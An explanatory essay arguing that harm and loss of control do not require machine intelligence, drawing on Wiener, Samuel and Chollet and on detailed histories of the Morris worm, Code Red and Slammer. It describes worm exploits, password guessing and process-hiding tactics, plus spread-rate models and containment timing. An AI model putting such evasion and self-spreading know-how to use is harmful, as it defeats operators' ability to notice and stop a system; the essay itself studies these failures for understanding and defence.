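# Computer worms and trading failures as evidence that harm does not require intelligence

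## The claim that machines without intelligence can be controlled

A computer worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other computers. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when, where or at what price to send orders to a market. Both have done serious damage before anyone could stop them. The Morris worm crippled much of the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya erased data inside companies across the world in 2017. Trading programs took part in the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Two years later Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, nearly collapsed after its software sent the market a flood of orders that nobody at the firm had intended.

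None of these programs could learn, which makes them hard to reconcile with a common view of machines and control. In public debate, the fear of losing control usually goes with the fear of machines cleverer than we are. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quoted the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that the new development was how close people had come to "being outsmarted". If control fails because a machine outsmarts us, then a machine that can't outsmart anyone should be controllable.

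### The inference and its terms

General intelligence here means the ability to cope with a wide range of tasks, including ones for which nothing has prepared the system. The comfortable view then runs like this:

1. A system without general intelligence has no aims of its own.
2. It cannot outmanoeuvre people, because it cannot find a way round an obstacle that its makers did not foresee.
3. So the people who run it can predict what it will do, stop it, or correct it.

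A system is *autonomous* if it acts without a person choosing or approving each step. A thermostat is autonomous in this sense, so autonomy does not require understanding or goals. *Adaptation* is a change in a system's behaviour in response to obstacles its makers did not provide for. According to the second line of the inference, an unintelligent system does not adapt. *Control* is the ability of the people responsible for a system to predict, notice, stop and undo what it does.

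The premises describe the machine, so they don't establish the conclusion that people can control it. Control also depends on how soon the operators hear of trouble, whether anyone can reach a switch, how many copies are already running, and what the machine is connected to. A fault can spread through these connections in a *cascade*, a failure in which each step triggers the next, so that the damage far exceeds the first fault. This can happen without any part of the system having a goal.

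The law professor Ryan Calo made the same distinction in Popular Science's 2015 article *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence*. He thought the near-term risks of AI came from autonomy, not intelligence. He worried about an algorithm that denies loans to large numbers of Black applicants because it has picked up a correlation in their browsing, even though no one involved is racist. The article's other examples include the 2010 crash.

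### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The argument is older than any of the cases. In May 1960, the journal *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) described an assumption he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that people often took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere or change its policy whenever they like. Wiener rejected both the assumption and the conclusion people drew from it.

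One of Wiener's two arguments was about learning. Between games, IBM's checkers programs could review the record of past play and change how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This argument does not apply to a worm whose instructions never change.

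Wiener's other argument was about time, and it doesn't depend on machines learning. Within a limited range of operation, machines act much faster and more precisely than people, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent in any way. People may not understand what a machine was doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. Wiener gave the example of a car that may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

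He then argued that a working off switch does not guarantee control, because human action depends on feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves yet be unable to stand, because he can no longer sense the position of his body. Similarly, an operator with a working switch but no timely information "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

Wiener gave two examples of how people can fail to stop a machine in time. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he has no spell to stop it. Even if he could have looked up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In the other example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.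 Wiener's point is that control depends on how fast a machine acts relative to how fast news of its effects reaches someone who can intervene, so even a slow machine can do harm before anyone stops it if the news is slower still.

Most of Wiener's article is about learning machines, but he remarked that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales work together. He thought "automata of a non-learning character" were probably already in use in push-button warfare. He advised anyone who starts a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt to be quite sure of the purpose they put into it.

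Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of the checkers programs that learned, replied in September, also in *Science*, with a paper titled as a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, he wrote, "barring, of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also supplied. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe in magic, or hold that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

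In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel has the better argument about where a machine's purposes come from, at least for programs that cannot learn. His point is also somewhat reassuring, because a machine with no will does not resent its off switch or invent new defences against it. It has only the defences that people wrote. But Wiener's argument about time still holds. Even if a person specified everything a program does, the program can finish before that person understands what is happening.

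"Put in" also covers more than what a programmer intends. A programmer who makes a mistake has unknowingly put it into the machine, and the machine isn't malfunctioning when it executes that mistake. Even a programmer who writes ten correct rules doesn't necessarily foresee what they will do when thousands of copies run at once, or when they interact with rules that somebody else wrote.

This is why worms and trading programs are a fairer test than a learning machine would be. People can always dispute whether a learning machine's behaviour came from its programmer. Samuel's premise holds about as completely as it ever could for a fixed program, so if people lose control of one anyway, the premise is not enough to secure control.

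### Intelligence as the efficiency of learning

Whether the programs were unintelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. They were very good at what they did, which counts as intelligence on some definitions, but not on that of François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. Enough built-in knowledge or training data can produce almost any level of skill at a known task, so we can learn little about a system from its skill alone.

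The formal version averages over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope:

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{Avg}\left[\,\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system up to that level, each weighted by its probability $P_C$. In the fraction, $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, $E$ is the relevant new information it receives in training, and $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the required behaviour goes beyond what the system's starting state and training supply.

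Chollet measures all three quantities by program length. Let $H(Sol)$ be the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and let $H(Sol \mid X)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces that solution when it has $X$ to work from. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol,\, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

where $IS_0$ is the system at the start and $TrainSol$ is the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

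In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 100 of those bits, gets 300 from training, and has to supply the other 600 itself. Its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. A fixed program contains the whole solution from the outset, so perhaps 10 bits are enough to point to it. The program's generalisation difficulty is 0.01, its prior knowledge is 0.99, and it gains nothing from experience, which gives a fraction of about 0.01 for the one task it can do. For every other task, no course of training brings it up to the required level, so the sum has no terms and the result is zero.

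Making the program more effective hardly raises its intelligence score, because skill is a multiplier in the formula and the score is close to zero to begin with. Strictly, the score doesn't apply to a fixed program at all. In Chollet's scheme, such a program is a "skill program", the output of an intelligent process that took place in the engineer's head. He wrote that the program itself is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that record a mathematical proof.

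He concedes that a program made of hard-coded rules may handle cases that are new to both it and its developer. A worm, for example, can break into a machine its author never heard of. It does this without changing its behaviour, because the machine happens to have the weakness that the worm's existing rules exploit.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to acquiring skill efficiently, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet himself disclaimed any "one true" definition. The dispute matters little here because the argument needs only a strict standard that the programs clearly fail, and Chollet's definition provides one.

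Chollet's formula has no term for how fast a system acts, how many computers it can reach, or how much damage it can do, so a low score is not evidence that a system is safe. Chollet mentions "risk efficiency" as a possible extension, but he means the risk to the learner itself as it gathers experience.

### What Chollet has said about risk

Chollet is a well-known sceptic about some AI dangers, but his statements don't show that he thinks machines without intelligence can be controlled. Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"* (2018) records that in 2017 he argued against an "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve itself would rapidly leave human ability behind. In The Verge's *Why video games and board games aren’t a good measure of AI* (2019), the interviewer summarised him as thinking that frightening stories about superintelligence have an unwarranted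 hold on the public's imagination. Both views concern machines far more capable than people, not what an unintelligent program can do.

In between, in 2018, he published an essay called "What worries me about AI". According to Nate Shivar's *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he worried about how companies and governments would use AI, given how easily simple techniques manipulate people. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* likewise presents the essay as a warning from inside the industry. His worry was about people using systems of quite ordinary ability, so if anything it weakens the idea that AI becomes dangerous only once it has general intelligence.

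More recently, Chollet has focused publicly on measurement. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast episode from March, introduces the third version of his ARC benchmark as a test of how efficiently a system learns and adapts in entirely new environments. The benchmark measures ability, so concluding that a system with a poor score is safe would require a separate argument.

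### Harmless, controllable, and unable to cause a catastrophe

The comfortable view usually travels as one thought, but it contains three claims:

- Unintelligent systems are harmless.
- People can control unintelligent systems.
- Unintelligent systems cannot cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or worse.

Wiener's car has no intelligence, is beyond the driver's control for the last half second, and does real harm, but nobody would call the result a catastrophe. Harm and loss of control can also occur separately. A chainsaw is harmful but controllable in competent hands. A program that copied itself everywhere and did nothing else might be uncontrollable and close to harmless.

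Hardly anyone defends the claim that machines without intelligence are harmless when it is stated on its own. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the idea of machines taking over but grants that AI "certainly can" be dangerous. In Popular Science, the roboticist Alan Winfield denied that the safety problem was about superintelligent machines taking over the world, but spoke of "rather dumb, unintelligent bits of AI having potentially major consequences". Both positions leave open whether operators can stop a harmful system in time.

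People can think highly of AI's intelligence and still be confident that it won't end in catastrophe. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who has at times argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. Kaplan still considers human extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

The three claims also need different evidence. One expensive accident is enough to refute the claim of harmlessness. Refuting the claim of controllability requires showing that the people responsible tried to predict, notice, stop or undo what the program was doing, and that they failed or succeeded too late. Loss of control does not establish that the harm would be catastrophic in scale, because a program can be entirely beyond its makers' control and still run out of things to damage.

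## How the Morris worm copied itself out of control

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can build a copy of itself, even though a builder might seem to need to be more complicated than the thing it builds. In his design, a constructor builds whatever machine a stored description specifies, and a copier duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and attaches the duplicate description to the new machine. If the stored description is of the assembly's own parts, the assembly builds a second assembly that has its own copy of the description and can repeat the process.

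Von Neumann's design works because the machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as a text to duplicate. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever. No step requires the machine to understand anything. Copying is much easier for a computer program, because a program is already a stored description and any computer can copy a file and run it. To spread, the program only has to get another computer to accept the copy.

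### The Xerox worms

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 networked computers, many of them idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) described using the idle machines to run a worm, a single computation spread over several computers with one "segment" on each. A segment queried machines one after another until it found an idle one, which then restarted with a copy of the program. The segments communicated with each other, and if one stopped communicating, the others found a replacement. Shoch and Hupp left out the code for using a disk, so that no worm could damage a user's files.

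One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded a copy of itself there, and the copy crashed. Shoch and Hupp guessed that the program had become corrupted in transit, so that its start-up code no longer worked. Because the worm was designed to repair itself by replacing missing segments, the surviving segments kept trying other idle machines, crashing each one they found.

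Some of the computers were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones still held working segments. The worm had a kill switch, so Shoch and Hupp sent a special message over the network that stopped every running segment at once. This left 100 crashed machines around the building.

Shoch and Hupp also identified ordinary network faults that could make a worm grow. If a two-segment worm lost the connection between its halves, each half replaced the other, so there were two worms when the connection came back. Shoch and Hupp wrote a monitoring program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. Operators could see every copy and send a command to all of them. After the early trials, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

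### How the Morris worm spread

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. According to the federal appeals court ruling in his case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor security was on computer networks by releasing a worm that would spread widely without drawing attention to itself. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers. The worm could run only on VAX and Sun 3 computers that used a version of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's.

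Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, set out the stages of an infection. In outline:

1. A copy of the worm drew up a list of other computers.
2. It tried several ways into each until one of them let it run commands there.
3. It sent over a starter program of 99 lines, which the target computer compiled and ran.
4. The starter connected back to the sender, fetched the main program in a VAX version and a Sun version, and ran whichever worked.
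5. The new copy hid itself and began again at the first stage.

The worm found most of its targets' addresses on the computers it had already infected. It read the files that list the machines a computer trusts, users' mail-forwarding addresses, and the table of network routes. It first attacked gateways, the machines that join one network to another. It also had routines for guessing addresses at random, but Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, never saw it attack a guessed address when they ran it at MIT, and they doubted that those routines worked.

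The worm carried two *exploits*, pieces of code or input that use a software flaw to gain access to a computer. One used the standard mail program, which had a testing mode that let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person. Many suppliers shipped the program with this mode switched on. The other used "finger", a service that reports who has an account on a computer. Finger read each request into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the request's length, so an overlong request could overwrite neighbouring memory and make the computer run instructions contained in the request.

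The remaining routes needed no programming error. Many computers let in users from trusted machines without asking for a password, and the worm tried to log in this way. It also guessed passwords, trying variations on the account holder's name, then a list of 432 words it carried, then the computer's spelling dictionary. Spafford reported that this method found over half the passwords at some sites. Since people often used the same password on several machines, one correct guess could give the worm access to others.

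Once running, the worm took the name of the ordinary Unix command interpreter so that it looked routine in a list of active programs. It read its files into memory and then deleted them. About every three minutes, it started a new copy of itself and ended the old one, so no single process ran long enough to stand out.

The Morris worm had no *payload*, the part of a malicious program that does something other than spread. In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley reported that he found nothing in the decompiled code that deleted files other than the worm's own, altered files, or sent passwords back to its author. The worm also had no mechanism to halt its own spread, as Spafford noted, so Morris had nothing like the Xerox stop message.

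### One copy in seven

Morris tried to limit the number of copies on each machine. A new copy was supposed to check for one already running, and if it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to determine which would quit. But Morris worried that administrators could defeat the worm with a decoy that imitated a running copy, so he gave each new copy a one-in-seven chance of becoming what Seeley called "immortal", meaning that it skipped the check and never took part in the exchange.

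The court described the rule slightly differently, saying that the worm duplicated itself on every seventh "yes" from a computer that already had it. Spafford, Seeley, and Eichin and Rochlis all worked from the code, and they agree that the choice was random and came before any question was asked. Their version is safer to rely on, though the average effect is much the same.

Suppose that $n$ copies arrive at one computer over time. About $n/7$ of them skip the check. The others meet in pairs, and one of each pair eventually quits, so roughly one survives. The number of permanent copies is then

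$$N(n) \approx 1 + \frac{n}{7}$$

Seven arrivals leave 2 copies running on a machine, 70 leave 11, and 700 leave about 101. Each copy uses little processor time because it spends much of its time asleep, but the number of copies has no upper limit. A fraction smaller than one in seven would only have slowed the growth. At one in a hundred, 700 arrivals would still have left 8 copies.

Morris had reason to think the exception was safe, because shutting a computer down killed every copy on it, and this typically happened every week or two. With one arrival a day and a shutdown after ten days, the formula gives two or three copies, which hardly anyone would notice. With 200 arrivals a day, it gives nearly 290. According to the court, Morris underestimated how often the worm would reach a machine that already had it. He could choose the fraction, but the number of arrivals depended on how many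 copies were running on all the neighbouring machines, so it rose as the worm spread. New copies also had no record of which computers their parents had infected, so they kept attacking the machine they had just come from.

Spafford thought the exception was probably the main cause of the overload, while Seeley treated it as one of several causes. A copy that lost the lottery went on guessing passwords and attacking other machines before it quit. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors. If several copies arrived within the same few seconds, none found an established copy to contact, and all but one became exempt from later checks. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could time out, and the new copy then carried on as if it were alone. An overloaded computer therefore accumulated permanent copies faster, which overloaded it further.

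Seeley's figures from the University of Utah suggest that these other faults mattered considerably. The computer science department's main machine reached its limit of 100 runnable processes 77 minutes after infection. For the one-in-seven rule alone to produce 100 permanent copies in that time, about 700 copies would have had to arrive, or nine a minute. Some of the processes were doubtless something else, but it's hard to explain a total near 100 without including copies that had been selected to quit and were still running.

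In *The Morris Worm*, the anthropologist Christopher Kelty argues that worms pose no "systemic" risk. On the view he describes, the danger to the network is the danger to one computer multiplied by the number of computers affected. This fits the flaws in the mail and finger programs, which people could fix machine by machine, but it doesn't fit the overload. One copy on an isolated computer did next to nothing, and the load that brought a machine down came from copies on other machines.

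### The night of 2 November

Eichin and Rochlis report from Cornell's mail logs that the worm started there at 5:02 p.m. Eastern time and infected a second Cornell machine two minutes later. This may have been a last test; the court found that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from. The worm was at Stanford by 9 p.m. It reached Berkeley at 10:04, and two staff members there soon noticed an unusual load. By 11:40 researchers at Berkeley had worked out two of the ways it spread and were shutting down network services.

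The worm infected the Utah machine at 11:49 p.m. Seeley tracked the machine's load average, roughly the number of jobs waiting to run, which was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It reached 5 at 12:21 a.m. and 16 at 1:01, and five minutes later the machine was unusable. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed all the copies at about 1:20, but by 1:41 new ones had pushed the load to 27. He shut the computer down at 1:49, but by 2:21 the load was 37, even though he was killing copies continuously.

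Forys could stop any copy of the worm he could see, and he could switch off the whole machine. But he still could not control the worm, because copies on other machines reinfected his faster than he could clean it.

Other people at first mistook the worm for an ordinary fault. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab thought it was a runaway local program. His group killed the unusual processes and went out for dinner, and only afterwards realised that something was arriving by mail. Spafford found Purdue's machines overloaded at 7:30 the next morning and asked for a restart because he suspected a recurring hardware fault. The machines were so slow that he couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm and a partial fix.

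Morris soon saw that the worm was multiplying far faster than he had expected. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists at 3:34 a.m. In it, Sudduth explained how to close the mail and finger routes and one of the remote-login services. Nobody else had yet worked out how the finger attack operated. A programmer at Berkeley figured it out at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues didn't read his message for about 12 hours.

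Sudduth's warning stalled at a relay computer, which its operators had taken off the network to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis give the delay as 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show the message reaching the relay at 3:47 on Thursday morning and the next machine at 2:23 on Saturday. Seeley also gives a delay of almost two days. By then the crisis was over. Morris, who knew the most about the program, had found out in time that it was going wrong, but he could not call it back or get word to the people who could stop it.

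### How administrators stopped it

Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first repair, which closed the hole in the mail program, shortly before 6 a.m. on Thursday. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler, the tool that turns a program's text into something a computer can run. This advice was more useful than the repair, because the worm needed the compiler on each new machine and renaming it blocked every route, including those nobody had discovered yet.

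At 2:50 p.m., Purdue staff found that machines with a repaired mail program were catching the worm again through other routes. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that this could happen, but hadn't publicised it. That evening Purdue staff confirmed a simpler defence. The worm gave its main file a fixed name where it could, so an administrator could stop it installing itself by creating a folder with that name in the right place.

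Many sites disconnected from the network. This protected machines that the worm hadn't yet reached, but it also cut the sites off from repairs and broke the chain of relays that carried mail to everyone else. Eichin and Rochlis judged that turning off only mail was worse, because the worm could still spread by other routes but warnings could no longer arrive by mail. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could exchange findings. Much of the other coordination depended on people who already knew one another, a weakness that led the US Defense Department's research agency to set up a permanent emergency team, CERT.

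By 5 a.m. on Friday the MIT group had reconstructed the worm's code. Most machines were back on the network by the following Tuesday, but stray copies kept trying to infect others until early December.

The worm could not adapt, which gave the administrators a large advantage. At the University of Pennsylvania, where none of the machines it attacked were vulnerable, the logs recorded 210 attempts in 12 hours, and the worm never found a new way in. Once people had found a defence, it worked against every copy. The damage was also easy to undo, since the worm had left users' files alone. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found lost computing and staff time but no permanent damage. It added that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread. The worm's author could have made those changes with a few more lines of code, without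 giving the worm any intelligence.

### The figure of 6,000 machines

Accounts of the worm usually say that it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. On Thursday evening two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000 had caught the worm. The 60,000 figure came from a presentation to network engineers the month before. The 10 per cent was "a pure guess", according to Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT when the 6,000 figure began to circulate. Reporters applied MIT's guessed rate to the whole network and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote that at least 6,000 machines had been hit.

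The caveats soon disappeared. GAO wrote in the body of its report that the worm had "reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers", but the published summary left out "reportedly". In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* still gave both the 6,000 and 10 per cent figures as fact.

Spafford's estimate was lower, at less than 5 per cent of machines, which would be under 3,000, but he didn't explain how he arrived at it. Seeley wrote only of "hundreds or thousands". One site is a poor guide to the rest, since between a third and a half of some 120 machines at one centre of the research institute SRI had the worm, while none of Pennsylvania's did. It is reasonable to say that the worm infected thousands of machines, but the figure of 6,000 was not measured.

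### What the court held about intent

Morris was the first person to stand trial under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, according to Kelty. A jury convicted him, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

The provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevents their authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. On appeal, Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorisation, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because he had not used the mail and finger programs for anything like their intended purpose, and the worm had got into computers where he had no account by guessing passwords.

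Morris also argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The records of Congress gave this some support, since a committee had described the offence as "malicious damage". But the court compared the law with the 1984 version it replaced. The older law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the new one put "intentionally" only before the access. The judges concluded that Congress had dropped the second requirement on purpose, and they upheld the conviction.

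By the court's account, Morris tried to keep the worm inconspicuous but miscalculated. The court did not find that he had meant to bring the machines down. Spafford was less ready to assume good intentions, and pointed out that nobody could tell the author's motive from the code. Under the court's reading of the law, the motive didn't matter, because Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers and was therefore answerable for what it did there.

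## How fast worms spread and how fast people can respond

The Morris worm took hours to spread across the United States, and administrators were already working out defences as it spread. Fifteen years later, another worm reached nearly all its targets in ten minutes. For worms, we can measure both of the speeds Wiener compared, that of the machine and that of the people watching it.

### The epidemic model

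Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described a worm's growth with an equation that epidemiologists use for infections. Let $N$ be the number of vulnerable machines and $a$ the share of them that the worm has infected. Let $K$ be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are clean. Later, some of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only $K(1-a)$ new ones per hour. There are $Na$ infected machines, so in a short time $dt$ the number of new infections is

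$$N\,da = (Na)\,K(1-a)\,dt$$

Dividing by $N$ gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1-a)$$

and the solution is

$$a = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}}$$

where $T$ is the moment at which the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. The solution is easier to read as a ratio of infected to clean machines, $a/(1-a) = e^{K(t-T)}$. This ratio doubles every $\ln 2/K$ hours. While $a$ is small, the number of infected machines doubles at almost the same interval. Near the end there are few clean machines left to find, so growth tails off. On a graph, the infected share makes an S, with a long flat start, a steep middle and a flat top.

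A worm spends most of its spreading time on the flat early part of the growth curve. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and a $K$ of 1.8 per hour, it needs about 5.1 hours to get from one machine to 10,000, but only another 3.2 hours to reach 90 per cent of the total. For those first five hours it has infected fewer than 3 per cent of the machines, so few people have any reason to notice it. Stopping it would also achieve the most in this period, because the number of machines to clean keeps doubling, and blocking the worm after it has infected most machines protects very few.

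The model assumes that all copies of the worm work at the same speed and choose targets at random, and that nobody repairs anything while it spreads. These assumptions are only roughly true of real worms.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 through a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for on 26 June. The first version spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Its copies all started their random number generators from the same values, so they worked through the same lists of addresses and kept attacking machines that already had the worm. On 19 July a version appeared that started each copy from a different value. Although the rest of the program was almost unchanged, the worm infected more than 359,000 internet addresses in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and Brown. At its peak it was infecting over 2,000 machines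 a minute.

Staniford and colleagues estimated $K$ at 1.8 per hour, and Moore, Shannon and Brown at 1.6, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 23 to 26 minutes. The model predicts the timing well. The new version started at about 10:00 Universal Time, and growth from a single machine at 1.8 per hour would reach the halfway point about seven hours later, at about 17:00. The curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the traffic puts the halfway point at 16:54.

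The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch, on the 20th of each month, from infecting machines to flooding the White House website with traffic. But some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept the worm active until 1 August, when its programming allowed it to spread again.

Staniford and colleagues estimated $K$ at only 0.7 for this second outbreak and inferred that owners had repaired more than half the machines. But Moore and colleagues, who had been testing 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day, found that owners had repaired only about 32 per cent before the worm returned and 64 per cent afterwards. The direct survey is better evidence, and it suggests that the drop in $K$ also had other causes.

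Repairs were slow partly because many owners didn't know they had anything to repair. The number of active infections rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, although web servers normally run all night. Moore, Shannon and Brown suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users had no idea they were running a web server. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but on 19 July it was attacking so often that many machines caught it while someone was installing the repair.

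### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a fix had been available for about six months. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the whole program was 376 bytes, about as many characters as a short paragraph.

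Code Red had to open a connection to each target, so it spent most of its time waiting for answers. Slammer fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network connection allowed. Each machine infected with Code Red tried about 11 addresses a second. Machines infected with Slammer averaged about 4,000 a second early in its spread, and the fastest one that Moore, Paxson and colleagues observed tried 26,000.

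The number of attempts determines $K$. There are $2^{32}$ possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a random attempt finds a vulnerable machine with probability $N/2^{32}$. If each copy makes $r$ attempts per second, then

$$K = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

At 4,000 attempts a second and with 75,000 vulnerable machines, each copy of Slammer finds a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of copies doubles about every 10 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, for the first minute. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses, but mistakes in Slammer's random number generator hid some machines from their monitors, so the true number was higher and the doubling time was shorter than 10 seconds.

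Moore, Paxson and colleagues mistakenly treat a doubling time of 8.5 seconds as equivalent to a $K$ of 7 per minute. In the model, a $K$ of 7 gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, and 8.5 seconds is $1/K$, the time in which the worm multiplies by about 2.7. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red contains the same error and should be about 26 minutes. For Slammer, the doubling time calculated from the number of attempts is closer to 8.5 seconds than to 5.9, so 8.5 is a reasonable figure to use. It is also the more cautious one.

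The worm needs about 16 doublings to spread from one machine to 75,000, since $2^{16}$ is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that takes a little over two minutes. Under the full equation, which accounts for the shrinking number of machines left to infect, the worm reaches half the vulnerable machines after 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90 per cent after 2 minutes 45 seconds.

Slammer's spread slowed because it ran out of network capacity, not because anyone intervened, and it took up to ten minutes to infect more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. Copies on the same network had to share one connection to the outside, and some networks failed altogether under the load. After about three minutes, the worm's total output levelled off at around 55 million infection attempts a second. That was about 730 from each of the 75,000 infected machines, less than a fifth of the early rate.

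Slammer had no payload, so its traffic alone did the damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights and interference with elections among the consequences. It also cites press reports that part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington, had failed. Most disruptions occurred because infected machines filled a site's connection with outgoing packets, which cut off every other computer there, or crashed the equipment that directs traffic. A few infected database servers could therefore take down an organisation's network even if every other machine was immune.

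People reacted to Slammer quickly by ordinary standards. Many sites were blocking its packets within an hour, while the first repair for the Morris worm had taken about half a day. They were lucky that Slammer used a network port that hardly any important traffic needed. If it had used the same port as ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did.

The filters relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that they did not limit the worm's spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected when the first filters went up. The network operators were able to block the worm's traffic, but like Wiener's operator, they learned too late that they needed to act.

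### What containment would have needed

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated worms under different defences. Their standard case resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 attempts a second from each copy. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95 per cent of runs. They used 95 per cent of runs rather than the average because a few lucky hits early on can put a worm far ahead. Four hours into the simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of runs.

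The simulations compared two defences. With blacklisting, every machine on the internet ignores an infected machine once someone has identified it. With content filtering, the network blocks every packet that contains the worm's code. Even if every machine took part, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes, while filtering could take up to two hours.

The epidemic model explains the 20 minutes. Under blacklisting, each infected machine infects others at a rate $K$ until it is cut off after the reaction time $R$, so it infects about $KR$ machines. If $KR$ is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the worm dies out. This requires $R$ to be shorter than $1/K$, which is almost exactly 20 minutes in the standard case. Filtering can start later because one detection is enough to block every copy. The worm spreads freely until then, but an average outbreak has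 reached only about 400 machines after two hours.

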